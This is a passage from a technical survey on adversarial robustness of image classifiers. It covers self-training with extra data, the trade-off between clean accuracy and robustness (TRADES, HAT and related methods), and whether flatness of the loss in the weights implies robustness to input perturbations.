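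Going from 200,000 images to 500,000 reduced all three accuracies, which Uesato and colleagues attribute to more images from outside the ten classes. Carmon and colleagues got good results with 500,000 images from the same collection. Their filter included a class for irrelevant images, while Uesato and colleagues ranked images by the confidence of a classifier that had only the ten classes. The filter may therefore matter as much as the number of images, though the two methods also differ in other ways.

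### From collected images to generated ones

Generated images are an alternative to collecting and filtering real ones. The survey *Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that Gowal and colleagues turned to diffusion models because large datasets take so much time and money to collect. These models learn to produce images by gradually removing noise. Wang and colleagues later showed that better diffusion models improve adversarial training further. A generator trained on the target dataset can produce any number of images, most of them of the right kind, so there is less need for a filter.

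The sample-size argument can't explain why this works. In the Gaussian model, a generator fitted to the labelled images would produce new ones centred on $w$ rather than $\mu$, so averaging them would only recover $w$. The lower bound also applies to every learning method, including one that trains a generator first. If a generator that has seen only the original training set improves robustness on photographs, the improvement has to come from assumptions about images built into its design. If the generator was trained on outside data, the improvement could come from that data instead.

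### Robustness with very few labels

*Efficient Semi-Supervised Adversarial Training via Latent Clustering-Based Data Reduction* (2025) examines how well self-training works when labels are much scarcer. Its few-label experiments use as little as 1% of CIFAR-10 (500 images) as the labelled set. To reduce the amount of unlabelled data, an intermediate model selects the 50,000 most useful images from a pool of 500,000. This number stays the same as the number of labels varies.

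The experiments compare two intermediate models, CLIP and a model trained by self-supervision on a random 5% of the unlabelled pool. With 1% or 10% of the labels, the final network was more robust with CLIP.

Uesato and colleagues' results on wrong labels suggest a reason. Their ordinary classifier, trained on 500 images, had an error rate of 48%, well above the range in which robust accuracy stayed about the same. The CLIP classifier that Zhang, Mai and colleagues tested had an error rate of 15% on CIFAR-10, within that range. However, the intermediate model also selects the images, so CLIP may have helped by choosing better images as well as by labelling them more accurately.

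## Why does smoothing cost clean accuracy, and can the cost be reduced?

Networks that resist attacks usually make more mistakes on unaltered images than ordinary networks do. Some researchers think this trade-off between accuracy and robustness is inherent in the images, while others blame too little training data or imperfect training methods. For small perturbations of photographs, the evidence favours the second view. Better methods have so far reduced the loss of accuracy but not eliminated it.

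### How large the cost is

Bunzel compared nearly all of 186 published robust models with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. The table shows how many percentage points of clean accuracy the robust models lost on average.

| Dataset and radius | Exact matches only | All matches |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2, 0.5 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity, 8/255 | 7.9 | 7.6 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity, 4/255 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
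| CIFAR-100, L-infinity, 8/255 | 14.0 | 17.5 |

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, robust models average 12 points lower clean accuracy than the best ordinary classifier of any design. Network design matters in this comparison because many robust models use older networks.

### Features that help accuracy and hurt robustness

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a simple distribution on which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. Each example has a label $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$. One strong feature equals $y$ with probability 0.95 and $-y$ otherwise. Each of $d$ weak features equals $\eta y$ plus noise with a standard deviation of 1.

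Let $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.03$. The sign of a single weak feature gives the right class only 51.2% of the time. The average of all $d$ weak features has a mean of $0.03y$ and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right 99.87% of the time. An L-infinity attacker with a radius of 0.06 can shift every weak feature by $-0.06y$, which moves the mean to $-0.03y$ and cuts the accuracy to 0.13%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time, with or without the attack.

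No combination of the features avoids the problem. If an attacker shifts the weak features of an image whose strong feature is right, the altered image looks exactly like a clean image from the other class whose strong feature is wrong. A classifier that labels those clean images correctly will therefore mislabel the altered ones. The clean images make up 5% of their class and the altered ones 95% of theirs, so each point of clean accuracy above 95% lowers the highest possible robust accuracy by 19 points. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, however much data it learns from.

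A smoothness penalty favours the strong feature here. A score equal to the strong feature and a score equal to the average of the weak features both have a gradient with an L1 norm of 1, but the first has a typical margin of 1 and the second has a typical margin of 0.03. At the same smoothness, the strong feature therefore tolerates an input change about 33 times as large.

Tsipras and colleagues found a similar pattern in linear classifiers on MNIST. The ordinary classifier gave weight even to pixels only weakly correlated with the label, while the robust one ignored them. Adding more of these pixels to an ordinary classifier raised its clean accuracy and lowered its robustness.

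### Are the classes too close together?

A conflict like this requires images of different classes that an attacker can make indistinguishable. Yang and colleagues looked for such images in real datasets by measuring the L-infinity distance from each training image to the nearest training image of another class. The table gives the smallest distance in each dataset. Restricted ImageNet contains only some of ImageNet's classes.

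| Dataset | Attack radius | Smallest distance between classes |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 |

These figures leave out a few duplicate or very noisy images. In every dataset, the smallest distance between images from different classes is more than twice the attack radius, so their perturbation balls never overlap.

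Yang and colleagues then proved that a smooth, accurate and robust classifier exists whenever the classes are at least $2r$ apart. For each class $i$, let

$$f_i(x) = \frac{1}{r}\,\text{dist}(x, \mathcal X_i),$$

where $\mathcal X_i$ is the set of all possible images of that class, and choose the class with the smallest $f_i$. An unaltered image has a value of 0 for its own class and at least 2 for every other class. A change of size $r$ alters each distance by at most $r$, so it alters each $f_i$ by at most 1. The image's own class therefore stays at or below 1 and the others stay at or above 1. Any smaller change leaves the answer correct.

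Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification. They object that the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues is not separated, because its noise has no upper limit and the classes overlap. That is true of the whole distribution, but a finite sample would not show it. Among 50,000 images drawn from the example with 10,000 weak features, the closest two images of different classes would be about 4 apart, more than 60 times the attack radius. The sample would pass the separation test, even though no classifier can be both accurate and robust on new images.

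The measurements therefore prove only that some classifier is accurate and robust on the images in these datasets. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that extending the result to new images requires assuming that the datasets represent all possible images. *It Is All About Data* (2023), a survey of research on how data affect robustness, describes estimates of the lowest robust error possible for any classifier on MNIST and CIFAR-10. These estimates are lower than the error of the best defences. Estimates from finite datasets have the same limitation.

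Even if a robust classifier exists, a network may be unable to learn it from the available data. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) illustrates this with a constructed family of problems. The sign of one coordinate always gives the label, so a simple linear rule reaches 100% clean accuracy. Each problem also has a perfectly robust classifier, but that classifier depends on an arbitrary yes-or-no function of the corners of a high-dimensional cube. With 30 dimensions there are over a billion corners, and knowing the label at one corner doesn't help predict the label at another.

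### Close neighbours of the wrong class

The separation result is compatible with Yu and colleagues' observation that a CIFAR-10 image's nearest neighbour often belongs to another class. Park, Kim and colleagues (2024) confirmed both findings in *Adversarial Feature Alignment*. The smallest L-infinity distance between CIFAR-10 classes was 0.211, yet a nearest-neighbour classifier using the same metric was right on only 18.23% of test images. With L2 distance, it was right on 35.46%.

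Separation is the absolute distance between classes, while the nearest-neighbour result depends on which class is closer. Suppose a photograph of a cat is 0.30 from the nearest dog and 0.35 from the nearest other cat. A nearest-neighbour classifier labels it a dog. But a ball of radius 0.031 around the photograph contains neither of the other images, so a classifier can label everything in the ball a cat without misclassifying the dog.

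Park and colleagues argue that the trade-off is nevertheless inherent in the pixel values. They call a dataset aligned if any two images of the same class are closer together than any two images of different classes, and show that real datasets are not aligned. However, a classifier can be accurate on a dataset that isn't aligned. MNIST isn't, and a nearest-neighbour classifier with L2 distance still gets 96.92% of its test digits right. Misalignment may make a robust classifier harder to learn from a limited number of images, but it does not make one impossible.

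### Learning from too few images

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) showed in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* that training for robustness can reduce accuracy even when a perfect classifier exists and every training label is correct. Their example is a linear model with three inputs, trained by choosing the weights with the smallest L2 norm among those that fit the training data.

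Let the true weights be $(1, 0, 1)$ and the only training input be $(0, 0, 1)$. The learner gets the third weight right and sets the other two to zero, so its only error is in the first weight. Now add a second input, $(1, 1, 0)$, whose correct output is 1. The first two weights must then sum to 1, and the learner picks the smallest such pair, $(0.5, 0.5)$. This reduces the error in the first weight from 1 to 0.5 but raises the error in the second from 0 to 0.5.

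The effect on accuracy depends on how much each input varies in practice. If the second input has ten times the variance of the first, the expected squared error rises from $1 \times 1^2 = 1$ to $1 \times 0.5^2 + 10 \times 0.5^2 = 2.75$. The extra example was correct, but it worsened the learner's guess about a direction the data did not determine. The problem disappears when there are enough examples to determine all three weights.

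Raghunathan and colleagues found a similar pattern on CIFAR-10, where the gap in clean accuracy between ordinary and adversarially trained networks shrank as they added labelled images. They extrapolate that the gap might vanish with unlimited data.

Tsipras and colleagues, by contrast, found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there were few training images, particularly on MNIST, and reduced it only as the training set grew. Both results can hold if the drop in clean accuracy first grows with the amount of data and later shrinks, and the benefit with few images was smaller on CIFAR-10 anyway. Neither experiment shows what happens with far more data than the standard benchmarks contain.

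### Which explanation fits best

If the trade-off were inherent in the images, we might expect to see it on the training set as well as on new images. Yang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results let us compare the two. The table gives accuracy in percent, with robust accuracy measured under ten-step PGD at a radius of 0.031.

| Training | Clean, training set | Clean, test set | Robust, training set | Robust, test set |
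|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100.00 | 93.81 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gradient penalty | 94.90 | 80.74 | 25.26 | 21.32 |
| LLR | 100.00 | 91.44 | 26.55 | 22.05 |
| Adversarial | 99.84 | 83.51 | 93.45 | 43.51 |
| TRADES, weight 6 | 98.93 | 84.46 | 91.23 | 48.58 |

Adversarially trained networks lose accuracy mainly on new images, which led Schmidt and colleagues to suspect a shortage of training data. This pattern doesn't prove that a shortage is the cause, because a large network could also memorise a sample from the distribution that Tsipras and colleagues constructed, where accuracy and robustness conflict however much data there is.

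The gradient penalty also lowers clean accuracy on the training set, so the network is underfitting. The low robustness of the gradient penalty and LLR may be partly due to poor settings, since both methods have done much better elsewhere.

Other results also suggest that much of the loss in clean accuracy is avoidable. On SVHN, adding dropout, which switches off random units during training to reduce overfitting, raised the TRADES network's clean accuracy from 91.83% to 93.46% and its robust accuracy from 58.12% to 63.24%. Robust self-training with unlabelled images can also raise both accuracies.

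Network size also affects how much clean accuracy is lost. On MNIST at a radius of 0.1, TRADES with a weight of 6 reduced a small network's clean accuracy from 99.20% to 97.54%. A larger network reached 99.59% with TRADES, slightly above its 99.51% with ordinary training, and kept 98.73% accuracy under PGD. Smoothing therefore need not reduce clean accuracy, at least on this dataset and at this radius.

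Ordinary networks probably rely on weak features that smoothing takes away. It is unclear whether photographs also contain robust features that could replace them. People can recognise most photographs after a change of 8/255, which suggests that such features exist. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people make more mistakes than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because the networks use features that people ignore. A small part of the loss of clean accuracy may therefore be unavoidable, and that part should grow with the radius. This may partly explain why LLR loses so much clean accuracy at 16/255, where attacks can erase parts of the picture.

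### TRADES and the two kinds of error

TRADES lets the designer choose how much clean accuracy to give up. Zhang and colleagues start from the fact that an attack can succeed in two ways. Either the classifier already gets the clean image wrong, or it gets the image right but the decision boundary passes within $\epsilon$ of it. Robust error is therefore the sum of natural error and boundary error:

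$$\mathcal R_{\text{rob}} = \mathcal R_{\text{nat}} + \mathcal R_{\text{bdy}} .$$

One of their CIFAR-10 networks had 84.92% clean accuracy and 56.61% accuracy under 20-step PGD, so its natural error was 15.08% and its measured boundary error was 28.31%. A stronger attack would raise only the boundary error.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the trade-off between natural and robust error with inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, in strips of width $\epsilon$ whose labels alternate. A classifier that follows the strips has no natural error, but its robust error is 100% because an attacker can always move an input into the next strip. A classifier that gives every input the same label has a natural error of 50%, but its robust error is also only 50%.

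Training cannot minimise either error directly, because both count mistakes and so have no useful gradient. For two classes, let the sign of a score $f(x)$ give the answer. An image adds to the boundary error only if some point $x'$ in its ball has a score of the opposite sign or zero, so that $f(x)f(x') \le 0$. Take a decreasing loss $\phi$ that is at least 1 at zero. It is then at least 1 for every such image, and its average is an upper bound on the boundary error. This leads to the objective

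$$\min_f \; \mathbb E\Big[\phi\big(f(x)\,y\big) + \max_{x' \in B(x,\epsilon)} \phi\big(f(x)f(x')/\lambda\big)\Big].$$

The first term reduces natural error and the second reduces boundary error. Zhang and colleagues proved that the resulting bound on robust error is tight for some distributions, but it may not be tight for photographs. For more than two classes, they use what they call a heuristic version, with weight $\beta = 1/\lambda$ on the second term, and robust self-training later adopted this form. In the usual setup, which Teymourian and colleagues also follow, the search takes ten PGD steps and $\beta$ is 6 on CIFAR-10.

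TRADES differs from VAT in its multi-step search and in how it updates the weights. VAT holds the prediction at $x$ fixed during the update, whereas the published TRADES algorithm differentiates through both the clean and perturbed predictions. TRADES can therefore reduce its penalty by making the clean prediction less confident, which may be one reason it lowers clean accuracy.

### What each point of robustness costs

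Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with different values of $\beta$. The table shows accuracy in percent, with robust accuracy measured under a 20-step PGD attack at a radius of 0.031. The last column is the gain in robust accuracy since the previous row divided by the loss in clean accuracy.

| Weight $\beta$ | Clean | Robust | Robust points gained per clean point lost |
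|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31 | 26.53 | – |
| 1 | 87.01 | 44.68 | 4.2 |
| 2 | 85.22 | 48.22 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 83.82 | 49.67 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 82.90 | 50.25 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 81.72 | 50.64 | 0.3 |

The first increase in the weight improves robustness with little loss of clean accuracy, but raising it from 4 to 5 loses about three points of clean accuracy for each point of robustness gained. The trade-off was better for a larger network, where raising $\beta$ from 1 to 6 increased robust accuracy from 49.14% to 56.61% and reduced clean accuracy from 88.64% to 84.92%, a gain of about two points of robustness for each clean point lost. On MNIST at a radius of 0.1, raising the weight from 0.1 to 5 increased robust accuracy by 4.6 points and reduced clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point.

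Gradient penalties also show diminishing returns. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues fine-tuned their ImageNet network with several penalty weights. Raising the weight from 1.2 to 1.4 increased accuracy under AutoAttack from 51.58% to 52.48% but reduced clean accuracy from 77.78% to about 76.3%. The weight on the ordinary loss fell from 0.8 to 0.6 at the same time, so the penalty's relative weight rose by more than half. This change added 0.6 points of robust accuracy for each point of clean accuracy lost, compared with an average of 8 when going from ordinary training to a weight of 1.2.

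At this stage, changing the method is a better way to gain robustness than increasing the penalty. Adversarial training had 4.5 points higher robust accuracy and 0.6 points lower clean accuracy than the penalty at a weight of 1.2, though it took more computation.

### Attempts to improve the exchange

Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli suspected that adversarial training pushes the decision boundary further from the training images than robustness requires. Their remedy, helper-based adversarial training (HAT), adds a term to TRADES, as *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2022) explains. HAT also trains on a helper example at $x + 2\delta$, where $\delta$ is the change that PGD finds. The helper's label is the class that an ordinary network predicts at $x + \delta$, according to *HALO* (2025).

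Suppose the radius is 8/255 and the attack makes the ordinary network classify a cat as a dog. TRADES still trains the new network to predict "cat" at 8/255, while the helper example trains it to predict "dog" at 16/255. The boundary can then lie between the two points, so more inputs can be classified as "dog". If the attack does not fool the ordinary network, the helper example keeps the label "cat".

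*Revisiting the Trade-off between Accuracy and Robustness via Weight Distribution of Filters* (2023) lists a ResNet-18 trained with HAT at 84.90% clean accuracy and 49.08% accuracy under AutoAttack. HALO describes HAT as more accurate than TRADES on clean images and similarly robust.

Park and colleagues instead train the network's internal features so that images of the same class lie close together, even under attack. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, they report 91.01% clean accuracy and 57.77% under a 20-step PGD attack, compared with 83.77% and 49.18% for adversarial training. That would be an unusually good trade-off, but 20-step PGD is too weak a test to establish it. Their explanation is also doubtful. If the features were well aligned, a nearest-neighbour classifier using them should do about as well as the network, but on CIFAR-100 it reached only 35.65% clean accuracy, compared with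 the network's 66.14%.

Some methods combine a robust network with an ordinary one. One such hybrid, MixedNUTS, has the smallest gap in clean accuracy to the best ordinary classifier, 4.27 points, of the robust CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 in Bunzel's comparison.

Recent gains with small networks have been modest. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) presents RPAT++ and compares it with ReBAT, which it describes as the previous best method for balancing clean and robust accuracy. The table gives CIFAR-10 results in percent for a PreActResNet-18.

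| Training | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| ReBAT | 82.09 | 50.72 |
| ReBAT with a stronger training attack | 77.57 | 50.91 |
| RPAT++ | 82.63 | 51.00 |

RPAT++ improves both figures, but by about half a point or less. The stronger training attack, with a radius of up to 10/255, raises robustness by 0.2 points but lowers clean accuracy by 4.5 points. RPAT++ is about two points more robust than the HAT network and two points less accurate on clean images, so it may simply strike a different balance between robustness and clean accuracy.

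Work from 2026 has not eliminated the loss of clean accuracy either. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) adds a module to an adversarially trained ResNet-18 and gains 4.99 points on CIFAR-10 under the worst of four attacks, again with a modest loss of clean accuracy. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) describes the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness as hard to handle.

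Larger improvements have come from better networks and more data. The average clean accuracy of the robust ImageNet models in Bunzel's collection rose from 62.56% for models published in 2019 to 77.35% for those from 2024. The most robust of them, a large Swin transformer, reaches 78.80% clean accuracy and 62.12% under AutoAttack at 4/255. Its clean accuracy is still about seven points below the 86.13% that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured for an ordinary Swin transformer of the same size.

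## Is flatness in the weights the same as flatness in the inputs?

The two kinds of flatness are related but not the same. Flattening the adversarial loss in the weights makes adversarially trained networks more robust, often with little drop in clean accuracy. But a network can look extremely flat in its weights even when an attacker can fool it on every test image.

### Turning an input change into a weight change

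The first layer of a network multiplies the image $x$ by a weight matrix $W$. Changing the image by $\delta$ adds $W\delta$ to the result, and changing the weights by $V$ adds $Vx$. The two changes have the same effect on the rest of the network if $Vx = W\delta$. The smallest such $V$ is

$$V = \frac{W\delta\,x^\top}{\|x\|_2^2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{\|V\|_F}{\|W\|_F} \le \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\|x\|_2}.$$

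A mid-grey CIFAR-10 image has an L2 length of about 28, so a weight change of at most 1.8% of the layer's size can match any input change of length 0.5. If no weight change within that limit raises the loss on this image much, no attack of length 0.5 can either.

However, $V$ depends on the image. An attacker chooses a new $\delta$ for every image, whereas a weight change affects all images at once, and weight-space flatness usually concerns their average loss. A weight change that raises the average loss over 50,000 images by only 0.01 could still raise the loss on one of them by 500.

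Yoo and Yoon (2025), in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, extend the matching argument to whole networks using a Taylor expansion. For every input change of size up to $\gamma$, they find a weight change with the same effect on the output, of size at most

$$\max_x \frac{\sigma_{\max}^{x}}{\sigma_{\min}^{\theta}}\;\gamma .$$

Here $\sigma_{\max}^{x}$ is the largest singular value of the output's Jacobian with respect to the input, and $\sigma_{\min}^{\theta}$ is the smallest singular value of its Jacobian with respect to the weights. A similar result holds in the other direction. Yoo and Yoon conclude that stability in either space brings stability in the other, but the ratio of singular values can make this a weak guarantee. If $\sigma_{\max}^{x} = 10$ and $\sigma_{\min}^{\theta} = 0.1$, the loss has to stay low for weight changes 100 times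 as large as the input changes.

### Perturbing the weights during adversarial training

*Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (Wu, Xia and Wang, 2020) used flatness in the weights to reduce overfitting. After 200 epochs of adversarial training on CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 had 84% robust accuracy on training images and only 43% on test images. Its test robustness had peaked around epoch 103. The adversarial loss was flat in the weights until then and became sharper as the gap between training and test robustness grew.

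Earlier researchers looked for this connection but missed it. They made adversarial examples for the original network and reused them after changing its weights, which underestimates the changed network's loss. Wu and colleagues made new adversarial examples each time they changed the weights.

Their method, adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), looks for the worst weights as well as the worst inputs:

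$$\min_\theta \;\max_{\|v_l\| \le \gamma\|\theta_l\|}\; \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \;\max_{\|\delta_i\|_p\le\epsilon} \ell(x_i+\delta_i,\,y_i;\,\theta+v).$$

Each image has its own $\delta_i$, but all the images share one $v$. The limit on $v$ in each layer $l$ is relative to the size of that layer's weights, because their absolute size means little. In a ReLU network, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 leaves every output unchanged.

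For each batch, training goes as follows.

1. Attack the images with ten-step PGD.
2. Take one gradient step in the weights that raises the average loss on the attacked images, within the limit for each layer.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss at the changed weights.
4. Undo the weight change, then use this gradient to update the original weights.

This adds about 8% to the training time. The table gives results in percent for large networks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The robust figures come from the checkpoint that did best on the test images, so they are slightly too high.

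| Training | Clean | Clean, with AWP | AutoAttack | AutoAttack, with AWP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 86.07 | 85.57 | 52.60 | 54.04 |
| TRADES | 84.65 | 85.36 | 53.08 | 56.17 |
| Robust self-training | 89.69 | 88.25 | 59.53 | 60.05 |

AWP helps most when networks train for too long. With the ResNet-18, it raised the final network's accuracy under 20-step PGD from 44.44% to 54.73%. The best checkpoint from ordinary adversarial training reached 52.79%, and the best from AWP reached 55.39%. Early stopping can therefore provide most, but not all, of the benefit.

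The direction of the weight change matters too. AWP's adversarial changes worked at 0.1% to 1% of the size of each layer's weights. Random changes had almost no effect up to 30%, and from 60% they made the network less robust.

A limit of 2% produced the flattest loss and the smallest gap between training and test robustness, but it lowered robustness on both training and test images. Wu and colleagues conclude that flatness narrows the gap, but improves test robustness only if the network is already robust on its training images.

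### How closely flatness tracks robustness

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, measured this relationship across many ways of training a CIFAR-10 network. Their average-case measure is the rise in the robust loss (the loss after a PGD attack) when the weights change at random:

$$\mathbb E_{v}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ell(x+\delta,y;\theta+v)\Big]-\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ell(x+\delta,y;\theta).$$

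A low value means a flat loss. The random changes to each layer can be up to half the size of its weights. As in AWP, this relative limit makes the measure insensitive to rescaling. The largest eigenvalue of the weight Hessian, another common measure, is sensitive to it. Rescaling one network changed this eigenvalue from 1,990 to 505 or 7,936 without affecting robustness.

The correlation between this measure and the robust loss was 0.85 for random weight changes but only 0.54 for worst-case ones. The lower figure is surprising, since AWP depends on worst-case changes. Stutz and colleagues point out that the worst-case measure is more sensitive to the chosen size of the weight changes, which makes it harder to compare across methods.

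The next table shows some of the networks, with their robust accuracy in percent under AutoAttack on 1,000 test images. Entropy-SGD is an optimiser that seeks flat regions.

| Training | Rise in robust loss | Robust, full training | Robust, early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra unlabelled images | 0.32 | 51.1 | 51.1 |
| AWP | 0.35 | 45.7 | 46.4 |
| TRADES | 0.57 | 43.3 | 46.6 |
| Entropy-SGD | 0.28 | 41.4 | 43.1 |
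| SiLU activations | 1.71 | 40.0 | 46.3 |
| Standard adversarial training | 1.21 | 37.2 | 45.4 |

Flatness was measured after full training, and it seems to largely track overfitting. With early stopping, standard adversarial training comes within a point of AWP in robust accuracy, and the SiLU network, by far the sharpest after full training, overtakes Entropy-SGD. Entropy-SGD gave the flattest network of the six but the lowest robust accuracy with early stopping.

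Confidence may also explain part of the correlation. A network that is very confident in its wrong answers has a high robust loss, and its loss is probably also sensitive to weight changes. Stutz and colleagues found that when the robust loss is above about 2.3, the loss from random guessing among ten classes, reducing the loss mostly makes the network less confident in its wrong answers and corrects few of them.

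All of this concerns the loss under attack. Stutz and colleagues say that one cannot expect flatness of the ordinary loss to correlate with robustness.

### Can a flat ordinary loss provide any robustness?

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) flattens the ordinary loss in the weights. It trains on unaltered images, but computes each update at weights shifted by one gradient step that increases the loss. Its designers wanted better clean accuracy. Wei, Zhu and Zhang (2023), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Alone can Improve Adversarial Robustness*, found that SAM also makes networks somewhat harder to attack. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results in percent under ten-step PGD.

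| Training | Clean | L-infinity, 1/255 | L-infinity, 2/255 | L2, 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.6 | 39.6 | 8.9 | 51.7 |
| SAM | 94.7 | 56.1 | 15.6 | 64.4 |
| Adversarial, L2, 16/255 | 94.5 | 82.2 | 61.7 | 84.5 |
| Adversarial, L-infinity, 8/255 | 84.2 | 81.5 | 78.4 | 80.8 |

These radii are at most a quarter of the usual ones. SAM's accuracy is only 15.6% at 2/255, and 6.5% on CIFAR-100, so there is little reason to expect any robustness at 8/255.

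The gain at small radii also holds under AutoAttack, a stronger test. In *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2024) ran this attack at an L2 radius of 32/255. SAM raised accuracy from 31.7% to 51.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 11.4% to 25.4% on CIFAR-100. On film reviews, it also reduced the success rate of one word-level attack from 22.7% to 17.1%.

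Zhang, He and colleagues recommend SAM as a substitute for adversarial training when clean accuracy matters more. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training at a tiny radius looks like the better choice, since it loses only 0.1 points of clean accuracy and is far more robust. The case for SAM is stronger on CIFAR-100, where its clean accuracy was 78.7%, versus 74.8% for the same adversarial training. SAM also takes only about twice as long as ordinary training.

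Wei and colleagues explain the effect using Tsipras and colleagues' distribution, which has one strong feature and $d$ weak ones. They give each weak feature a weight of 1 and calculate the best weight for the strong one. Adversarial training multiplies this weight by $\eta/(\eta-\epsilon)$, which is 3 when $\eta = 0.03$ and $\epsilon = 0.02$. They state that SAM multiplies it by about $1 + \tfrac23\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the size of SAM's change to the weights.

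However, their proof replaces $e^{-w^2/2d}$ with $e^{-w^2}$ partway through. Keeping the original expression gives about $1 + \rho^2/(3d)$. With 10,000 weak features, the predicted increase is then 20,000 times smaller than stated. SAM still favours the strong feature in this model, but by far too little to explain the experiments.

### A measure that combines curvature and weight size

Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, which appeared at the ICLR 2026 conference, tried to derive a robustness guarantee from weight-space flatness. They divide the network into a feature extractor $\phi$, which turns the image into a vector of features, and a last weight matrix $w$, which turns the features into logits. Their measure, relative sharpness, is the squared size of $w$ times the trace of the loss's Hessian with respect to $w$. For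 one image and the cross-entropy loss, it has a closed form:

$$\kappa = \|w\|_F^2\;\|\phi(x)\|_2^2\;\sum_j p_j(1-p_j).$$

The last factor depends only on the network's confidence and, as in VAT's penalty, shrinks as that confidence grows.

The guarantee uses the matching argument from the first layer, applied to the last. Suppose that $\phi$ has Lipschitz constant $L$ and that the features have length at least $r$. An input change of size $\delta$ then changes the features by at most $L\delta$, and a relative change in $w$ of at most $\Delta = L\delta/r$ has the same effect on the logits. A Taylor expansion bounds the resulting change in the loss by

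$$\Delta\,\|w\|_F\|\nabla_w\ell\|_F + \tfrac12\Delta^2\kappa + \text{a third-order remainder}.$$

Walter and colleagues drop the first term because the gradient vanishes at a minimum. If the loss may rise by at most $\tau$, what remains gives a radius within which the network is supposed to be safe. The radius grows as $\kappa$ shrinks, but only up to a limit. With $k$ classes, $m$ features and images rescaled to a length of at most 1, the limit is

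$$\frac{r}{L^2}\left(\frac{24\,\tau}{km}\right)^{1/3}.$$

For $L = 10$, $r = 1$, $k = 10$, $m = 512$ and $\tau = 0.5$, this is about 0.0013. On the same scale, the usual L2 attack radius on CIFAR-10 is about 0.009. Even with a perfectly flat loss, the guarantee would therefore cover only a small part of the attack ball. Walter and colleagues did not intend the bound to be tight in practice.

### Flat regions where the network is wrong

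The formula for relative sharpness does not contain the correct label, so a confidently wrong answer gets the same low value as a confidently right one. Walter and colleagues tracked the measure during PGD attacks at 8/255. It peaked near the decision boundary, where the network is least certain, then fell almost to zero as the network became confident in the wrong class. They call these flat regions of wrong answers the "Uncanny Valley".

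"Flat" here means low curvature, so a flat region can still be steep. With two classes and a margin of −10, the second derivative of the loss with respect to the margin is about 0.00005, but the first derivative is almost −1. The loss kept rising during the attacks because it is nearly a steep straight line there.

Confidence also makes the measure easy to manipulate. Multiplying $w$ by a large number makes the network more confident without changing any predicted class, and $\kappa$ falls towards zero because $p_j(1-p_j)$ shrinks faster than $\|w\|_F^2$ grows. When Walter and colleagues multiplied $w$ by 100, a ResNet-18's accuracy under PGD rose from 0% to 93%. The increase came from gradient masking, since adversarial examples made for the original network still fooled the scaled one every time.

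Scaling flattened the loss close to each image. At large scales, the loss stayed almost constant for the first steps of an attack and then rose sharply. Images with lower sharpness had wider flat regions around them. Walter and colleagues conclude that flatness implies local but not global robustness.

An adversarially trained network had flat regions about 20 times as wide as those of an ordinary network. But the trace of its Hessian was 1.0, compared with 0.6 for the ordinary network, so the more robust network was less flat by that measure. Walter and colleagues attribute the higher trace to the robust network's lower confidence.

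### The 2026 critique

*When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (Opazo, September 2026) showed that even the local guarantee is wrong as published. At a minimum, the gradient of the average loss is zero, but usually only because nonzero gradients for individual images cancel out.

Opazo's counterexample has one feature and three training examples, all at $x = 1$. Two belong to class 1 and one to class 0. The best classifier gives class 1 a probability of 2/3, so none of the three individual gradients is zero. Moving a class 1 example from $x = 1$ to $x = 0.99$ raises its loss by 0.00232, while the published bound allows only 0.000011. For a tolerance of 0.0001, the bound certifies a radius of 0.0299, but this move of 0.01 raises the loss by about 23 times the tolerance.

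The missing first-order term matters in real networks too. Opazo changed the features of 2,048 test images in each of five CIFAR-10 networks. When the change was 0.1% of the features' length, the loss rose by more than the curvature term in every case, and the first-order term was typically about 11 times as large as the curvature term.

The second problem is that $\kappa$ can change while the network's predictions stay the same. Adding the same vector to every row of $w$ shifts all the logits by the same amount, which does not change the softmax output. For example, with two classes, one feature, and weights 1 and −1, the squared size of $w$ is 2. Adding 10 to both weights gives 11 and 9, with a squared size of 202, so $\kappa$ is 101 times as large for the same classifier. The original definition of relative flatness avoids this problem, which arises from the simpler upper bound that Walter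 and colleagues use in its place.

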